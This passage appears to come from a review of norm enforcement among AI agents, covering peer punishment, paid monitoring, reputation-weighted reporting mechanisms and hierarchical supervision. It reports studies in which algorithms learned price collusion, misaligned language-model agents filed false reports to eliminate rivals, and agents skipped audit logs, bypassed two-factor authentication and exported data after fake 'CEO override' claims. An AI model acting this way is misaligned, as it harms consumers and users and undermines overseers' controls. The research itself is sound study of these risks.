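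Peer enforcement spreads the work of monitoring across the population, and no single supervisor's mistake can mislead a whole cluster. It also suits agents with different owners, who may not accept a common supervisor.

Peers can learn to enforce a norm that nobody designed. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish deviations with temporary price wars. This norm was bad for buyers. The paper also cites work by Boyd and Richerson showing that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group. Designers therefore can't assume that peers will enforce the right norm.

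### Why an agent may not bother

Enforcing a norm burdens the enforcer but benefits the whole group. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a market in which a cheated trader could broadcast a warning. The warning helped other traders, but the victim risked retaliation. This is a second-order dilemma, in which agents are tempted both to break the norm and to leave its enforcement to others.

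Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested how language models handle this dilemma. Their game uses the same 20 tokens per round and multiplier of 1.6 as Seyedin and colleagues' game with a manager, but any member can punish. Seven agents play 15 rounds, choosing in each round between two groups with separate common pools. In one group, members get another 20 tokens that they can keep or spend on rewarding or punishing other members. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment takes away 3.

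Suppose all seven agents join the group with sanctions, and one keeps its 20 tokens while the others contribute everything. The one that keeps its tokens gains about 15.4 tokens. Each token spent on punishment takes three from the offender, so the others must spend six in total to make the offense unprofitable. If the offender then starts contributing, each of the others gains about 4.6 tokens a round. An agent that spent all six tokens itself would recover them in two rounds, but agents that spent nothing would gain the same amount each round.

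The table compares some of the results with figures from an earlier experiment on people. The share of people who chose sanctions comes from the final rounds.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
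| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. The Llama agents contributed nearly everything but rarely punished. The threat of punishment may have led them to contribute, or they may have been willing to anyway. The experiment therefore shows that some models choose to be subject to sanctions, but not that sanctions kept them cooperative.

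The o1 and o3-mini models, which reason at length before they answer, generally contributed less than the others. o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) also reports that reasoning reduces cooperation and the punishment of those who don't cooperate. The o1 and o3-mini models are early reasoning models, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run for two of the five versions they tested.

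Agents that do punish may choose the wrong targets. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that a punishment stage did not increase cooperation among small open models, which tended to punish contributors. Anagnou and Salge describe a simulation in which Horiguchi and colleagues instructed agents to be very bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, nearly all the agents cheated and punished those who punished cheating.

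Language models also seem unlikely to set up peer punishment. *Internal vs. External* (2026) describes 30 runs in which agents discussed what rules their group should have. The agents proposed many penalties, but always for an overseer or the simulation to administer. They never proposed that members pay to punish one another.

In most of these games, the experimenters either told the agents to maximise their payoff or explained how the game would calculate it. Anagnou and Salge point out that such games can't show what agents would treat as worth protecting when nobody gives them a score. For example, an agent that buys supplies for a company may try both to get a good deal and to help the seller's agent.

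### Paying agents to watch one another

A designer can give agents a reason to monitor each other by rewarding them. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) proposes a scheme for a website whose norms forbid, for instance, abusive comments and copyrighted images. An agent spends one token to submit a post. Another agent can volunteer to check the post, which takes some effort. If it finds a violation, it earns tokens and the site discards the post. An agent without tokens can't post, so it has a reason to volunteer.

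Suppose first that violations are accidents and that a share b of all posts contains one. The reward for finding a violation is 1/b tokens. If one post in five breaks a norm, the reward is five tokens, so a check earns one token on average, exactly enough for one post.

Agents volunteer only while they hold fewer than a certain number of tokens. With too many tokens in circulation, nobody volunteers, and with too few, many agents can't afford to post. The scheme therefore keeps the total constant by having randomly chosen agents receive the fees and pay the rewards. An agent may have to pay for someone else's violation, but Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, note that accidents are equally likely for everyone. On average, each agent therefore pays as much as it would if the scheme charged the violators.

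Alechina and colleagues prove that if there are enough agents and they care enough about future payoffs, this scheme has an approximate equilibrium in which monitors catch every violation. In simulations with 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens stayed close to the theoretical prediction. The scheme also has an equilibrium in which nobody volunteers and every post goes up unchecked, so the designer has to steer agents towards the better one.

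Perfect enforcement is impossible when agents break the norm deliberately. If monitors caught every violation, no agent would attempt one, so monitors would never find anything or earn a reward. To save effort, they would report posts as fine without checking them, and agents would start to break the norm again.

The scheme can still make violations as rare as the designer wants. Suppose a good post is worth 1 to its author, and a bad one is worth 2 if it goes up and 0 if a monitor catches it. If the site has half of all posts checked, a bad post is worth 1 on average, and the author has no reason to prefer it. The designer also chooses a tolerable rate of violations, β\*, and pays monitors 1/β\* tokens for each one they find. If the actual rate is β and an unchecked bad post is worth κ, the site has posts checked with probability

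1 − β\* / (β · κ)

With a tolerable rate of 1%, monitors earn 100 tokens per violation. If the actual rate rises to 2%, the site has monitors check 75% of posts. A bad post is then worth only 0.5 on average, so agents submit fewer of them. If the rate falls below 1%, checks become less frequent and violations become profitable again. The scheme needs a few violations because monitors would otherwise have nothing to find.

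All of this assumes that a monitor can prove a violation with evidence that others can check with almost no effort. Others could then reject a false report immediately. The assumption is plausible for a copied photograph, but much less so for a misleading advertisement.

### False reports as a weapon

Ye and Steinhardt, in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied reporting among language models when violations are harder to prove. They built three simulated environments, each of which ran for 15 rounds:

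- In social media marketing, 16 to 64 agents each advertised a product. In every round, 64 simulated users voted for their favourite post, and an agent's reward was its number of votes. The norms, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, banned deceptive claims, among other things.
- In chatbot competition, 16 to 64 agents met in pairs and answered the same user request. The agent that more of the five simulated users preferred earned 1 point. The norms came from OpenAI's policies and covered harmful content and privacy, for example.
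- In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents shared a lake with 3,000 fish and decided how many to catch each round. If the stock fell below 100, the fishery collapsed for everyone. The norms, adapted from a United Nations code, required sustainable fishing and honesty about catches.

Half of the agents were misaligned. In some runs, Ye and Steinhardt had trained these agents on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. In other runs, they used prompts to make the agents misaligned. The mildest prompt was an instruction to win at all costs, a second was a hint that the agents could use the enforcement system to eliminate rivals, and a third was an explicit instruction to eliminate rivals by filing reports.

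Ye and Steinhardt let any agent report any other. Their first mechanism, Naive, removed every reported agent for the rest of the run. In marketing and chatbot competition, the retrained misaligned agents filed a far larger share of false reports than the good agents did. The mechanism removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators. One misaligned agent reasoned that it should report a rival because their products competed directly. A second model family, GPT-OSS, behaved similarly.

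In the fishery, the retrained agents' reports were mostly accurate, which Ye and Steinhardt attribute to incentives. A marketing agent gains from the removal of any rival, honest or not, whereas a fishing agent is harmed most by agents that overfish, so it has a selfish reason to report real offenders. But agents with the mildest aggressive prompt made false reports indiscriminately, and within three rounds most of the fishing agents were gone.

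### From counting reports to weighing them

Ye and Steinhardt then compared Naive with four other mechanisms:

- Checked sends every report to a verifier, a small language model that reads the target's actions from the last three rounds and the reporter's reason. If the verifier finds a clear violation, the mechanism removes the target.
- Backfire does the same, but removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report.
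- RepVote gives every agent a reputation that depends on how accurate its past reports were. It calls the verifier only when the reports against a target carry enough weight.
- EscRepVote works like RepVote, but each further false report costs an agent more than the one before.

Under RepVote, an agent with v valid and f false reports has the reputation

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

Under EscRepVote, it has

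ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k · (1 + 2 + … + f))

The constants give a new agent a reputation of 2/3. In EscRepVote, the penalty factor k is 3 by default, so an agent's first false report counts as three, its second as six and its third as nine. An agent with four valid and two false reports has a reputation of 6/9, or 0.67, under RepVote. Under EscRepVote, its two false reports count as nine in total, so its reputation is 6/16, or 0.375.

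When an agent reports a target, the mechanism adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score. Once the score reaches 2/3, the verifier checks the target, and the mechanism updates the reporters' reputations and resets the score. Under RepVote, the agent in the example can still trigger a check alone, just as a new agent can. Under EscRepVote, it needs another agent to report the target too, or it must repeat its report in a later round.

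The escalating penalty defends against agents that hide false reports among valid ones. The table shows how many valid reports an agent needs to keep its reputation at 2/3. The middle column is for a simpler rule, under which every false report counts as three.

| False reports | RepVote | Fixed penalty | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |

An agent that files one false report for every two valid ones can therefore keep its standing under RepVote, but not under EscRepVote. Ng and Shen tested a reputation system for traders that has the same weakness as RepVote. A trader's score moves a tenth of the way towards 1 after an honest trade and a tenth of the way towards 0 after a dishonest one, so a trader who cheats one partner in ten keeps a score of about 0.9.

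The table for reporters covers one agent at a time, so it doesn't show that several agents with poor reputations could still trigger a check by reporting the same target. An agent that could leave and return under another name would also get its 2/3 back. Alechina and colleagues avoid the equivalent problem by giving newcomers no tokens.

### How well the five mechanisms worked

Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by comparing the rates at which it removed violators and compliant agents. Random removal scores 1, and a mechanism that always removes violators at three times the rate of compliant agents scores 3. A second language model judged afterwards which agents had broken the norms, and it agreed with a more thorough judge on 81% to 89% of agents.

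The table gives averages over eight runs. "Aggressive", "hinted" and "explicit" refer to the three prompts, from mildest to strongest.

| Environment and misaligned agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, retrained | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing, aggressive | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, hinted | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
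| Marketing, explicit | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, retrained | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots, aggressive | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, hinted | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, explicit | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, retrained | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, aggressive | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
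| Fishery, hinted | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, explicit | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never scored below 1.77. Backfire came first in five settings, more than any other mechanism, but also had the lowest score in the table, 0.72. RepVote had the highest single score, 7.65.

Backfire works best when misaligned agents flood the system with false reports, because it removes any agent whose report is rejected. But it also removes honest agents that make a mistake or whose valid report the verifier rejects. EscRepVote never removes an agent for reporting and only gives its future reports less weight.

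Whether Backfire or EscRepVote works better depends on the adversary. Averaged over all 12 settings, Backfire scores 3.03 and EscRepVote 2.76. In the six settings where no prompt suggested eliminating rivals, Backfire averages 2.35 and EscRepVote 3.12. Ye and Steinhardt recommend EscRepVote to designers who don't know what kind of misaligned agent to expect.

Small differences in the table mean little. EscRepVote with the usual k of 3 scored 2.76 against retrained marketing agents in the table, but 3.40 when Ye and Steinhardt repeated some settings with four runs to test different values of k. A mechanism can also score high without catching most violators. One that steadily removed 15% of violators and 2% of compliant agents would score 7.5. The scores also don't measure whether the threat of removal made the remaining agents behave better.

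EscRepVote, which weighs reports, also used less of the verifier's computation than Checked in 8 of the 12 settings, though it used 71% more in one.

### Doing without a central judge

Four of these five mechanisms are hybrids in which peers detect violations and a central verifier judges them. The fifth, Naive, still needs the platform to carry out removals. Unlike a supervisor in the founding experiments, the verifier examines only agents that others have reported and sends them no guidance.

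A central party also did well in Ng and Shen's simulated market, where 18 language-model agents had to trade to obtain the goods they needed. Ng and Shen compared eight arrangements, including reputations, complaints and sanctions that traders paid for themselves. Mediation, which allowed traders to have a neutral party run by the simulation carry out the exchange, worked best. Attackers with optimised prompts reduced honest traders' gains by 13.3% but could not make the market collapse.

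Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, replaced the central judge with a shared record in a simulated town where agents could steal from or attack one another. The record held a signed entry for every action, and each organisation could check the entries itself. The researchers used only Grok models, whose earlier simulated society had been the most violent.

When victims could report from anywhere, the record confirmed 92% of reports, compared with 42% when proof depended on witnesses. Crime was lower with the record in four of five pairs of runs. But sanctions did not change the behaviour of sanctioned agents. Half of the time, a sanctioned agent committed its next crime within about an hour of game time. One agent, whose prompt encouraged crime, committed at least 86% of the offences. Offenders also targeted the agents that had reported them, so the victim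 in Ng and Shen's market would have been right to fear retaliation here.

Refusing forbidden actions worked better than punishing them. When the shared rules rejected any entry for a crime before it took effect, no crimes occurred. This is regimentation that doesn't depend on any single party being trustworthy. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also tested a central host that cheated for its own organisation. It let through 71 of the organisation's crimes and confirmed all 55 of its false accusations. When the shared record replaced the host, the same attempts to cheat led to no crimes or false convictions in ten runs.

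Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind the record, though they registered their plans in advance and published their data. The agents also could not attack the protocol itself. Its rules can cover only what a program can decide from the entries, such as which action an agent took and how often. They cannot cover whether a message misleads its readers, so a norm against deceptive advertising would still need somebody to judge the reports.

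## Hierarchical, flat and fully central control compared

The value of supervisors depends on how well the same population does without them and under a single controller. Few experiments compare these arrangements directly, and most that do concern conventions, which agents have no reason to break once everyone shares them.

### Supervised and flat learning

Yu and colleagues (2015) compared supervised agents with flat learners based on Sen and Airiau's model. Over 1,000 runs, they measured the average reward, the success rate (the share of runs in which all 100 agents came to choose the same action) and the number of steps this took. The supervised agents did better on all three measures, whether they tuned their learning rate, their exploration rate or both. In a separate test with only the learning rate tuned, their advantage grew with the number of actions.

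The settings partly explain the difference in reward. If flat learners keep exploring at the fixed rate of 0.01, their average reward can't rise above about 0.96, even after they have all learned the same convention.

The success rate is better evidence. Even with that much exploration, a flat population that has learned a convention should pass the test within a few rounds, so the extra failures among flat learners probably come from subnorms that never dissolved.

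The 2018 comparison with flat learners whose rates fell on a fixed schedule has a different problem, because it changed the agents' partners as well as their supervision. Yu describes the flat learners as learning with agents from anywhere in the population, while the supervised agents met only their neighbours.

A comparison with agents that adapt their own learning without supervisors would be a tougher test. *An Adaptive Learning Framework for Efficient Emergence of Social Norms*, by Yu, Lv and colleagues, applies adaptive learning to the same problem, but Yang and colleagues did not include that framework in their 2018 experiments.

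### Results in four games

Yang and colleagues compared their method, HHLS, with the 2015 method and flat learning in four games with six actions each. The table shows the average payoff each population settled at.

| Game | Flat learning | 2015 method | HHLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Anti-coordination | 1 | failed | 1 |
| High penalties | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| High penalties, random payoffs | 7 | 7 | 10 |

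In plain coordination, supervision affected only the speed. HHLS was fastest, the 2015 method came next, and flat learning was slowest. In anti-coordination, the 2015 method did worse than no supervisors, because its supervisors ignore roles.

In the high-penalty games, only HHLS reached a 10-point convention. The 2015 supervisors, which counted votes, did no better than flat learning, so how supervisors evaluate actions matters more in these games than having a hierarchy.

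The gap was even wider in larger games. Yang and colleagues report that with more than six actions, neither of the other two methods settled on any convention within 10,000 rounds, while HHLS found one of the best conventions in about 200.

These results may be somewhat biased in favor of HHLS. The paper lists one set of starting values, including a learning rate of 0.99 and an exploration rate of 0.93, and gives no separate settings for the other methods. The 2015 method was designed to start at 0.1 and 0.01, and a high exploration rate can trap its agents.

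When Yang and colleagues ran the 2015 method on a two-action game where both conventions are equally good, it settled on action *a* slightly more often than on *b*. The original method breaks ties at random, so it should settle on each equally often. Their version may therefore differ from the original.

To test how easily a minority can sway a population, Yang and colleagues added agents that always played *b*. Oddly, flat learners followed these agents more readily than supervised agents did. Supervisors weaken the influence of neighbours on one another, which protects a population from a stubborn minority but also makes it harder for a minority with a better convention to win the others over.

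### What the supervisors add to HHLS

HHLS differs from ordinary flat learning mainly in its supervisors and its optimistic bonus. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of each by removing them one at a time and rerunning the high-penalty game.

| Method | Three actions | Six actions |
|---|---|---|
| Full HHLS | best convention | best convention |
| No optimistic bonus | best convention, much slower | failed |
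| No guidance from supervisors | best convention, much slower | failed |

Either component was enough in the small game if the agents had time, but in the larger game they needed both. This is the best evidence that the supervisors themselves contribute something, because the agents without guidance still had the optimistic bonus that the ordinary flat learners lacked.

The size of the contribution is less certain. Yang and colleagues write that only the full method could reach the best convention fast and that the other two failed, but this does not show whether the other two would have reached it eventually.

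It is also unclear how agents without guidance stopped exploring, because the published HHLS formula for lowering the exploration rate depends on the supervisor's suggestions. If the rate stayed at 0.93, an agent would take its best-rated action in only 7% of rounds, and the population would be unlikely to settle on a norm. The unsupervised agents did settle on one in the three-action game, so their exploration rate must have been lowered in some other way. A poorly chosen schedule for lowering it could partly explain their failure with six actions.

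### Cluster size as a dial

A designer can move between flat and central control by changing the size of the clusters. The system is flat if every cluster has one member, because each agent then supervises only itself. If one cluster contains every agent, its supervisor is a central controller.

Yang and colleagues varied the number of agents per supervisor from 1 to 100 in a population of 100 agents playing the six-action game with high penalties. Larger clusters reached a convention sooner, up to about 15 agents per supervisor, beyond which the time levelled off at around 100 rounds. Seven supervisors could therefore do about as well as one, with each handling about a seventh of the reports.

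The experiment does not show whether 15 is the right cluster size for other populations. If a supervisor mainly needs enough reports to judge each action, 15 might be enough even among 10,000 agents. If it needs to see a certain share of the population, the clusters would have to grow with the population.

The 2015 results support the second possibility. When Yu and colleagues kept clusters at four by four and enlarged the population, the agents learned about as quickly but reached less agreement. A four-by-four cluster covers 16% of a ten-by-ten grid but less than 2% of a 30-by-30 grid. Bigger clusters increased agreement in the larger grid. HHLS slowed down in larger populations when cluster size stayed constant, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the growing number of supervisors that have to agree.

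More central control can have drawbacks besides workload. *Coordination in centralized and decentralized systems* (Veetil, 2017) modelled a simple coordination problem in an economy. The centralised system coordinated its parts faster, but the decentralised one coped better with communication errors. The best degree of central control therefore depends partly on how reliable the messages are.

### The price of governance

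Yu proposed choosing the cluster size with a single score. It combines two quantities, each between 0 and 1:

- The price of anarchy is the performance lost compared with central control, as a share of the performance under central control.
- The price of monarchy is the cost of administration, as a share of its cost under central control.

In the norm experiment, the loss is the share of agents outside the common convention. The cost is the agents' distance from the supervisor at the centre of their block. The price of governance is then

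PoG = √(loss² + cost²)

The score is the distance from the origin on a graph of cost against loss. A lower score is better.

Yu simulated a 30-by-30 grid with blocks of different sizes and fitted a curve to the results:

f(x) = 0.0174 / (x + 0.0299) + 0.0821

The formula doesn't define x, but x only makes sense as the cost. The loss is then 0.66 with no administration and falls to 0.10 under full central control. If x were the loss, a perfectly coordinated population would have a cost of 0.66, and the curve could reach the cost of central control, which is 1 by definition, only if the loss were negative.

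Even with x as the cost, the curve doesn't quite match the definitions. Loss is measured against central control, so central control's own loss should be 0, but the curve gives 0.10. In the norm experiment, however, Yu counts the agents outside the convention instead of comparing each result with central control. Either some agents stay outside the convention under a single supervisor, or the curve fits poorly at the central-control end.

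The geometry of the grid determines the cost of each block size. The average straight-line distance from an agent to the centre is 2.65 squares in a seven-by-seven block and 11.47 on the whole grid, so the cost of seven-by-seven blocks is 2.65 / 11.47 = 0.23. The table combines these costs with the losses from Yu's curve.

| Block | Agents per supervisor | Cost | Loss | Price of governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
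| 1 × 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 7 × 7 | 49 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 30 × 30 | 900 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The lowest point on the curve has a cost of 0.13 and a loss of 0.19, which matches blocks of four by four. Yu reports an optimum of seven by seven, which doesn't fit the curve. Measuring distance in steps along the grid gives almost the same costs. Swapping the axes doesn't explain the mismatch either, since the best cost would then be 0.19, closest to blocks of six by six.

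The table leaves out the agents left over at the edge when four-by-four or seven-by-seven blocks don't fill the 30-by-30 grid exactly. Yu puts these agents into one group, where many would be far from their supervisor. Including them would raise the score for both block sizes, so it would not make the reported optimum correct. Five-by-five blocks, which fill the grid exactly, might then have the lowest score.

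In the 2019 conference version of the paper, Yu no longer gives a best block size and says only that most of the improvement comes with blocks less than ten agents wide. The table supports this broader claim. Four-by-four blocks achieve about five-sixths of the possible reduction in loss at 13% of the cost of central control, and the score hardly changes between three-by-three and five-by-five blocks.

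### How much the score depends on the designer

The square-root formula treats a given amount of loss as equally bad as the same amount of cost. Yu chose it as an illustration, and a designer is free to use another. The same losses and costs then lead to different answers:

| How the designer combines loss and cost | Best block |
|---|---|
| Adds them | 3 × 3 |
| Uses Yu's formula | 4 × 4 |
| Uses Yu's formula with the loss doubled | 6 × 6 |
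| Uses Yu's formula with the loss tripled | 8 × 8 |

Letting the designer choose the weights is reasonable, because a blocked fire exit and a missed sales target don't deserve the same weight. But the optimum then depends on the designer's priorities as much as on the agents, so nobody can use it to show that hierarchy is best in general.

The way communication overhead is measured matters even more. Distance suits a king who sends messengers across a country, but it may have little to do with the overhead of messages between programs on a network. Each of the 900 agents sends one report and receives one reply per round, whether there is one supervisor or fifty. Yu acknowledges that the number of messages may be almost the same, but argues that central control still causes more congestion because everyone uses the same channel.

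If a designer measured administrative overhead by counting messages instead of distance, central control would have about as much overhead as any other arrangement with supervisors. It would then be the best choice, because it also has the smallest loss. If the designer instead measured overhead as the share of all agents that report to one supervisor, seven-by-seven and eight-by-eight blocks would be about equally good. A compromise is therefore best only if administrative overhead rises with cluster size.

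### The bar problem and larger populations

Yu ran 1,000 trials of the bar experiment, each lasting 1,000 nights. Without supervisors, attendance fluctuated around the bar's limit of 540. Nine supervisors, each with a ten-by-ten block, greatly reduced the number of overcrowded nights, and a single supervisor reduced it further.

The compared systems differ in learning method as well as in degree of central control. The unsupervised agents only imitated other agents' probabilities of attending, while the supervisors used Q-learning, so some of the benefit may come from a better learning method rather than from supervision. Agents that ran the same Q-learning on their own would be a fairer baseline.

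For this problem, Yu rescales the average rewards so that the best cluster size has a loss of 0 and the worst has a loss of 1, so the price of governance doesn't show how much supervision helps. Rewards ranging from 0.50 to 0.52 would produce losses from 0 to 1, just as rewards ranging from 0.1 to 0.9 would.

Yu also found that larger populations had a lower optimal price of governance, concluded that the method suits large systems, and suggested that this helps explain why countries and companies have hierarchies. The finding seems to contradict the norm experiments, in which larger populations were harder to coordinate.

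The difference probably arises because cost is measured relative to central control, and a central controller is further from its agents on a larger grid. Ten-by-ten blocks cost about a third as much as central control on a 30-by-30 grid, but about a sixth as much on a 60-by-60 grid. The score can therefore fall even if the agents coordinate no better. A larger population may make hierarchy more attractive than central control while making coordination harder in absolute terms.

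### Peer and central punishment among people

Experiments on people bear more directly on prescribed rules. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let group members pay to punish one another, and people contributed far more to a common pool than they did without punishment. In *Centralized Sanctioning and Legitimate Authority Promote Cooperation in Humans* (2011), Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman gave a single monitor the power to punish. Their 1,543 participants, all Ugandan farmers, contributed more under a monitor they had elected than under one picked at random. Peer and central punishment can both support cooperation, but neither experiment compared the two. The farmers' response also suggests that people care how an enforcer was chosen, which a simple Q-learner cannot do.

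### Teams of language models

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) is the most systematic comparison of team structures for language-model agents. It measures how well teams complete tasks, not whether they follow norms, so an agent that finished a financial analysis by opening a forbidden file could still count as successful.

The study covers 260 combinations of model, task and structure, with the same tools and similar computing budgets. A single agent served as the baseline for four kinds of team:

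- Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their results without checking them.
- Decentralised agents discuss the task with one another until they agree.
- Centralised agents report to one coordinator, which divides up the work and checks the results.
- Hybrid teams have a coordinator but can also talk among themselves.

The table gives average success rates for five of the six sets of tasks.

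| Task | Single agent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 33.2% | 28.2% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | 49.4% | 50.6% |

Neither structure was best on every set of tasks. Financial analysis divides easily into parts, such as company filings and news, so a coordinator could give each agent a separate job. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before, yet teams assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check the inventory when a single agent could have made the item in three turns. On the sixth set, which consisted of tasks in a computer terminal, a coordinator lowered the success rate from 34.4% to 27.8%.

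Kim and colleagues also examined how errors spread. They used the agents' records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, with a single agent set to 1. The other column shows how much more computation each structure used than a single agent.

| Structure | Error factor | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17.2 | 58% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 263% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 285% |
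| Hybrid | 5.1 | 515% |

Teams with a coordinator had the lowest error factor, with nearly the same overhead as teams whose agents held discussions as peers. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the coordinator's ability to catch mistakes before they enter the final result. Independent agents have no such checkpoint.

Independent teams completed 37.0% of tasks and single agents completed 46.6%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17.2 times as the error factor might suggest. The error factor had no statistically significant relationship with success once the analysis controlled for other features of the teams. The results support having a coordinator check work, but they don't show that it makes a large difference to the outcome.

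They also do not test the kind of hierarchy that Yu and Yang simulated. The teams had at most four agents, and a coordinator supervised all of them, so the centralised team resembles Yu's single governor more than a population with several supervisors. The hybrid team let workers talk to each other but did not add another layer or a second supervisor.

Adding agents tended to lower performance where a single agent already solved more than about 45% of tasks. The tests used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and stronger models would pass that threshold in more settings. A designer might then add a supervisor to check compliance even though it doesn't improve the team's performance.

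Coordination overhead also grows with team size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, and that both total tokens and tokens per agent rose in larger teams. This optimum isn't comparable with the 15 agents per supervisor in HHLS, because it concerns the tokens used to produce software, while the HHLS figure concerns how many reports a supervisor needs to find a good convention.

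## What happens when a supervisor fails or is wrong

A supervisor can stop working, push a fixed preference of its own, pass on its subordinates' errors, or competently enforce a bad norm. Each failure causes different damage and needs a different remedy.

### Missing supervisors and missing messages

Yang and colleagues disabled some supervisors in the six-action game with high penalties, and the population still settled on one convention. This took longer when they disabled more supervisors, but the population still did better than flat learners. Agents without a supervisor learned only from their own encounters, but many of the agents they met were receiving guidance.

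The experiment's use of degree grouping probably helped, because this method ignores location, so agents that had lost their supervisor could have neighbours with working ones. If the clusters had been square blocks of a grid, each lost supervisor would have left a whole neighbourhood without guidance. The slowdown also can't stay gradual until no supervisors are left. When Yang and colleagues removed all guidance in this game, the agents failed to find a best convention, so some minimum number of supervisors has to survive.

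A missing supervisor matters more for a prescribed rule, which agents may start breaking as soon as nobody enforces it. The designer has to decide in advance whether agents should stop or carry on unchecked when their supervisor is down.

In a team of language models, messages can fail even when every agent works properly. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran such teams more than 29,000 times, dropping, delaying or altering a message in most runs. The resulting failures were always visible at once when a worker's evidence never arrived, but 76.2% gave no immediate signal when the evidence arrived with parts missing. In one run, a verifier accepted a well-formed message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. Specifying the contents of reports, as Li and Wang suggest, would let the recipient reject such a message.

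### Stubborn agents above and below

A hierarchy reduces the influence of stubborn subordinates, which always play the same action, as the comparison with flat learning showed. In another test, Yang and colleagues divided 500 agents into 20 clusters and placed stubborn agents either among the subordinates or among the supervisors. The population adopted the stubborn agents' action faster when the stubborn agents were supervisors.

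Both results follow from the same structure. A cluster had 25 members on average, so a stubborn subordinate sent its supervisor one report among about 25. A stubborn supervisor played against its neighbours like any other agent, but its guidance also reached the whole cluster. The game had two actions, and an HHLS supervisor forbids whichever it rates lower, so if it always rates *b* higher, all its subordinates have to play *b* in the next round. Larger clusters can speed up agreement, but they also let a stubborn supervisor mislead more agents.

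Part of the difference may come from the supervisors' positions in the network. Degree grouping picks a disproportionate number of supervisors from the few very well-connected agents, whose actions spread quickly anyway.

Language models can give a supervisor similar influence because of its title alone. *Belief in Authority* (2026) reports that in discussions between agents, those with authoritative roles held their positions while the others were more flexible. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), five agents handled clinical cases in sequence, and the third made a biased recommendation. The team was always wrong when the prompts for the last two agents emphasised the third agent's experience, and made no errors without that text. The prompts contained no instruction to follow the authority, and included a statement that authorities may be wrong.

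An attacker may be able to make agents break prescribed rules without controlling the supervisor, by claiming authority. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) tested agents on workplace rules and found that claims such as "CEO override" cut compliance by nearly 49% on average. Agents skipped audit logs, bypassed two-factor authentication and exported sensitive data without encryption. Subordinates therefore need a way to verify who sent an instruction, unless a gateway like AWS's blocks the forbidden request.

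### Overturning a settled convention

A population that has already agreed on a convention is harder to sway, but sometimes only slightly. In the three-action game with high penalties, Yang and colleagues let 100 agents settle on action *a*, which took about 190 steps. They then replaced the 20 best-connected agents with stubborn agents that always played *c*, an equally good convention. By about step 450, the whole population had switched to *c*.

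In a plain two-action game, late intervention became reliable only with more than 50 stubborn agents, far more than it took at the start of a run. The payoffs help explain why 20 were enough in the other game. Suppose a share x of an agent's neighbours play *c* and the rest play *a*. In the high-penalty game, playing *a* earns

10(1 − x) − 30x = 10 − 40x

on average, while the safe action *b* earns 0. The agent does better to abandon *a* once more than a quarter of its neighbours play *c*. In the plain game, it has no reason to switch until more than half of them do. Heavy penalties therefore make an established convention easier to disrupt.

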